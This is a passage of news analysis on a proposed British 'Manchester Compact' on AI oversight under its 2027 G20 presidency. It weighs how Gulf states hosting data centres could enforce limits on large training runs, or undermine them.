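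An international agreement could fill some of these gaps, but Britain's proposal is less ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Those aims do not include a limit on training, and G20 declarations are not legally binding.

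A host that supported a stricter agreement could enforce it in ways that Washington cannot. The UAE could order every data centre on its territory to register large training runs, admit foreign inspectors and cut the power to any unapproved run. Its rulers could issue such an order without waiting for a parliament. Electricity records would help inspectors find large clusters, but would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

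The same government could also undermine an agreement by inviting developers whose own countries had stopped them. The reward would grow as more countries joined, because a host outside the agreement would have less competition for those customers and could gain a technical lead for its own models. Even without cheating, the government might undermine the agreement by refusing inspections on grounds of military secrecy, particularly at the proposed mountain sites, because other countries would then be unsure whether to keep complying.

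Gulf governments would probably expect something in return for accepting inspections, such as guaranteed access to the best approved models or a role in writing the rules. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, but the UAE and Qatar do not, so Britain would have to bring them in separately. If only Saudi Arabia signed, the Abu Dhabi campus would remain outside the compact.
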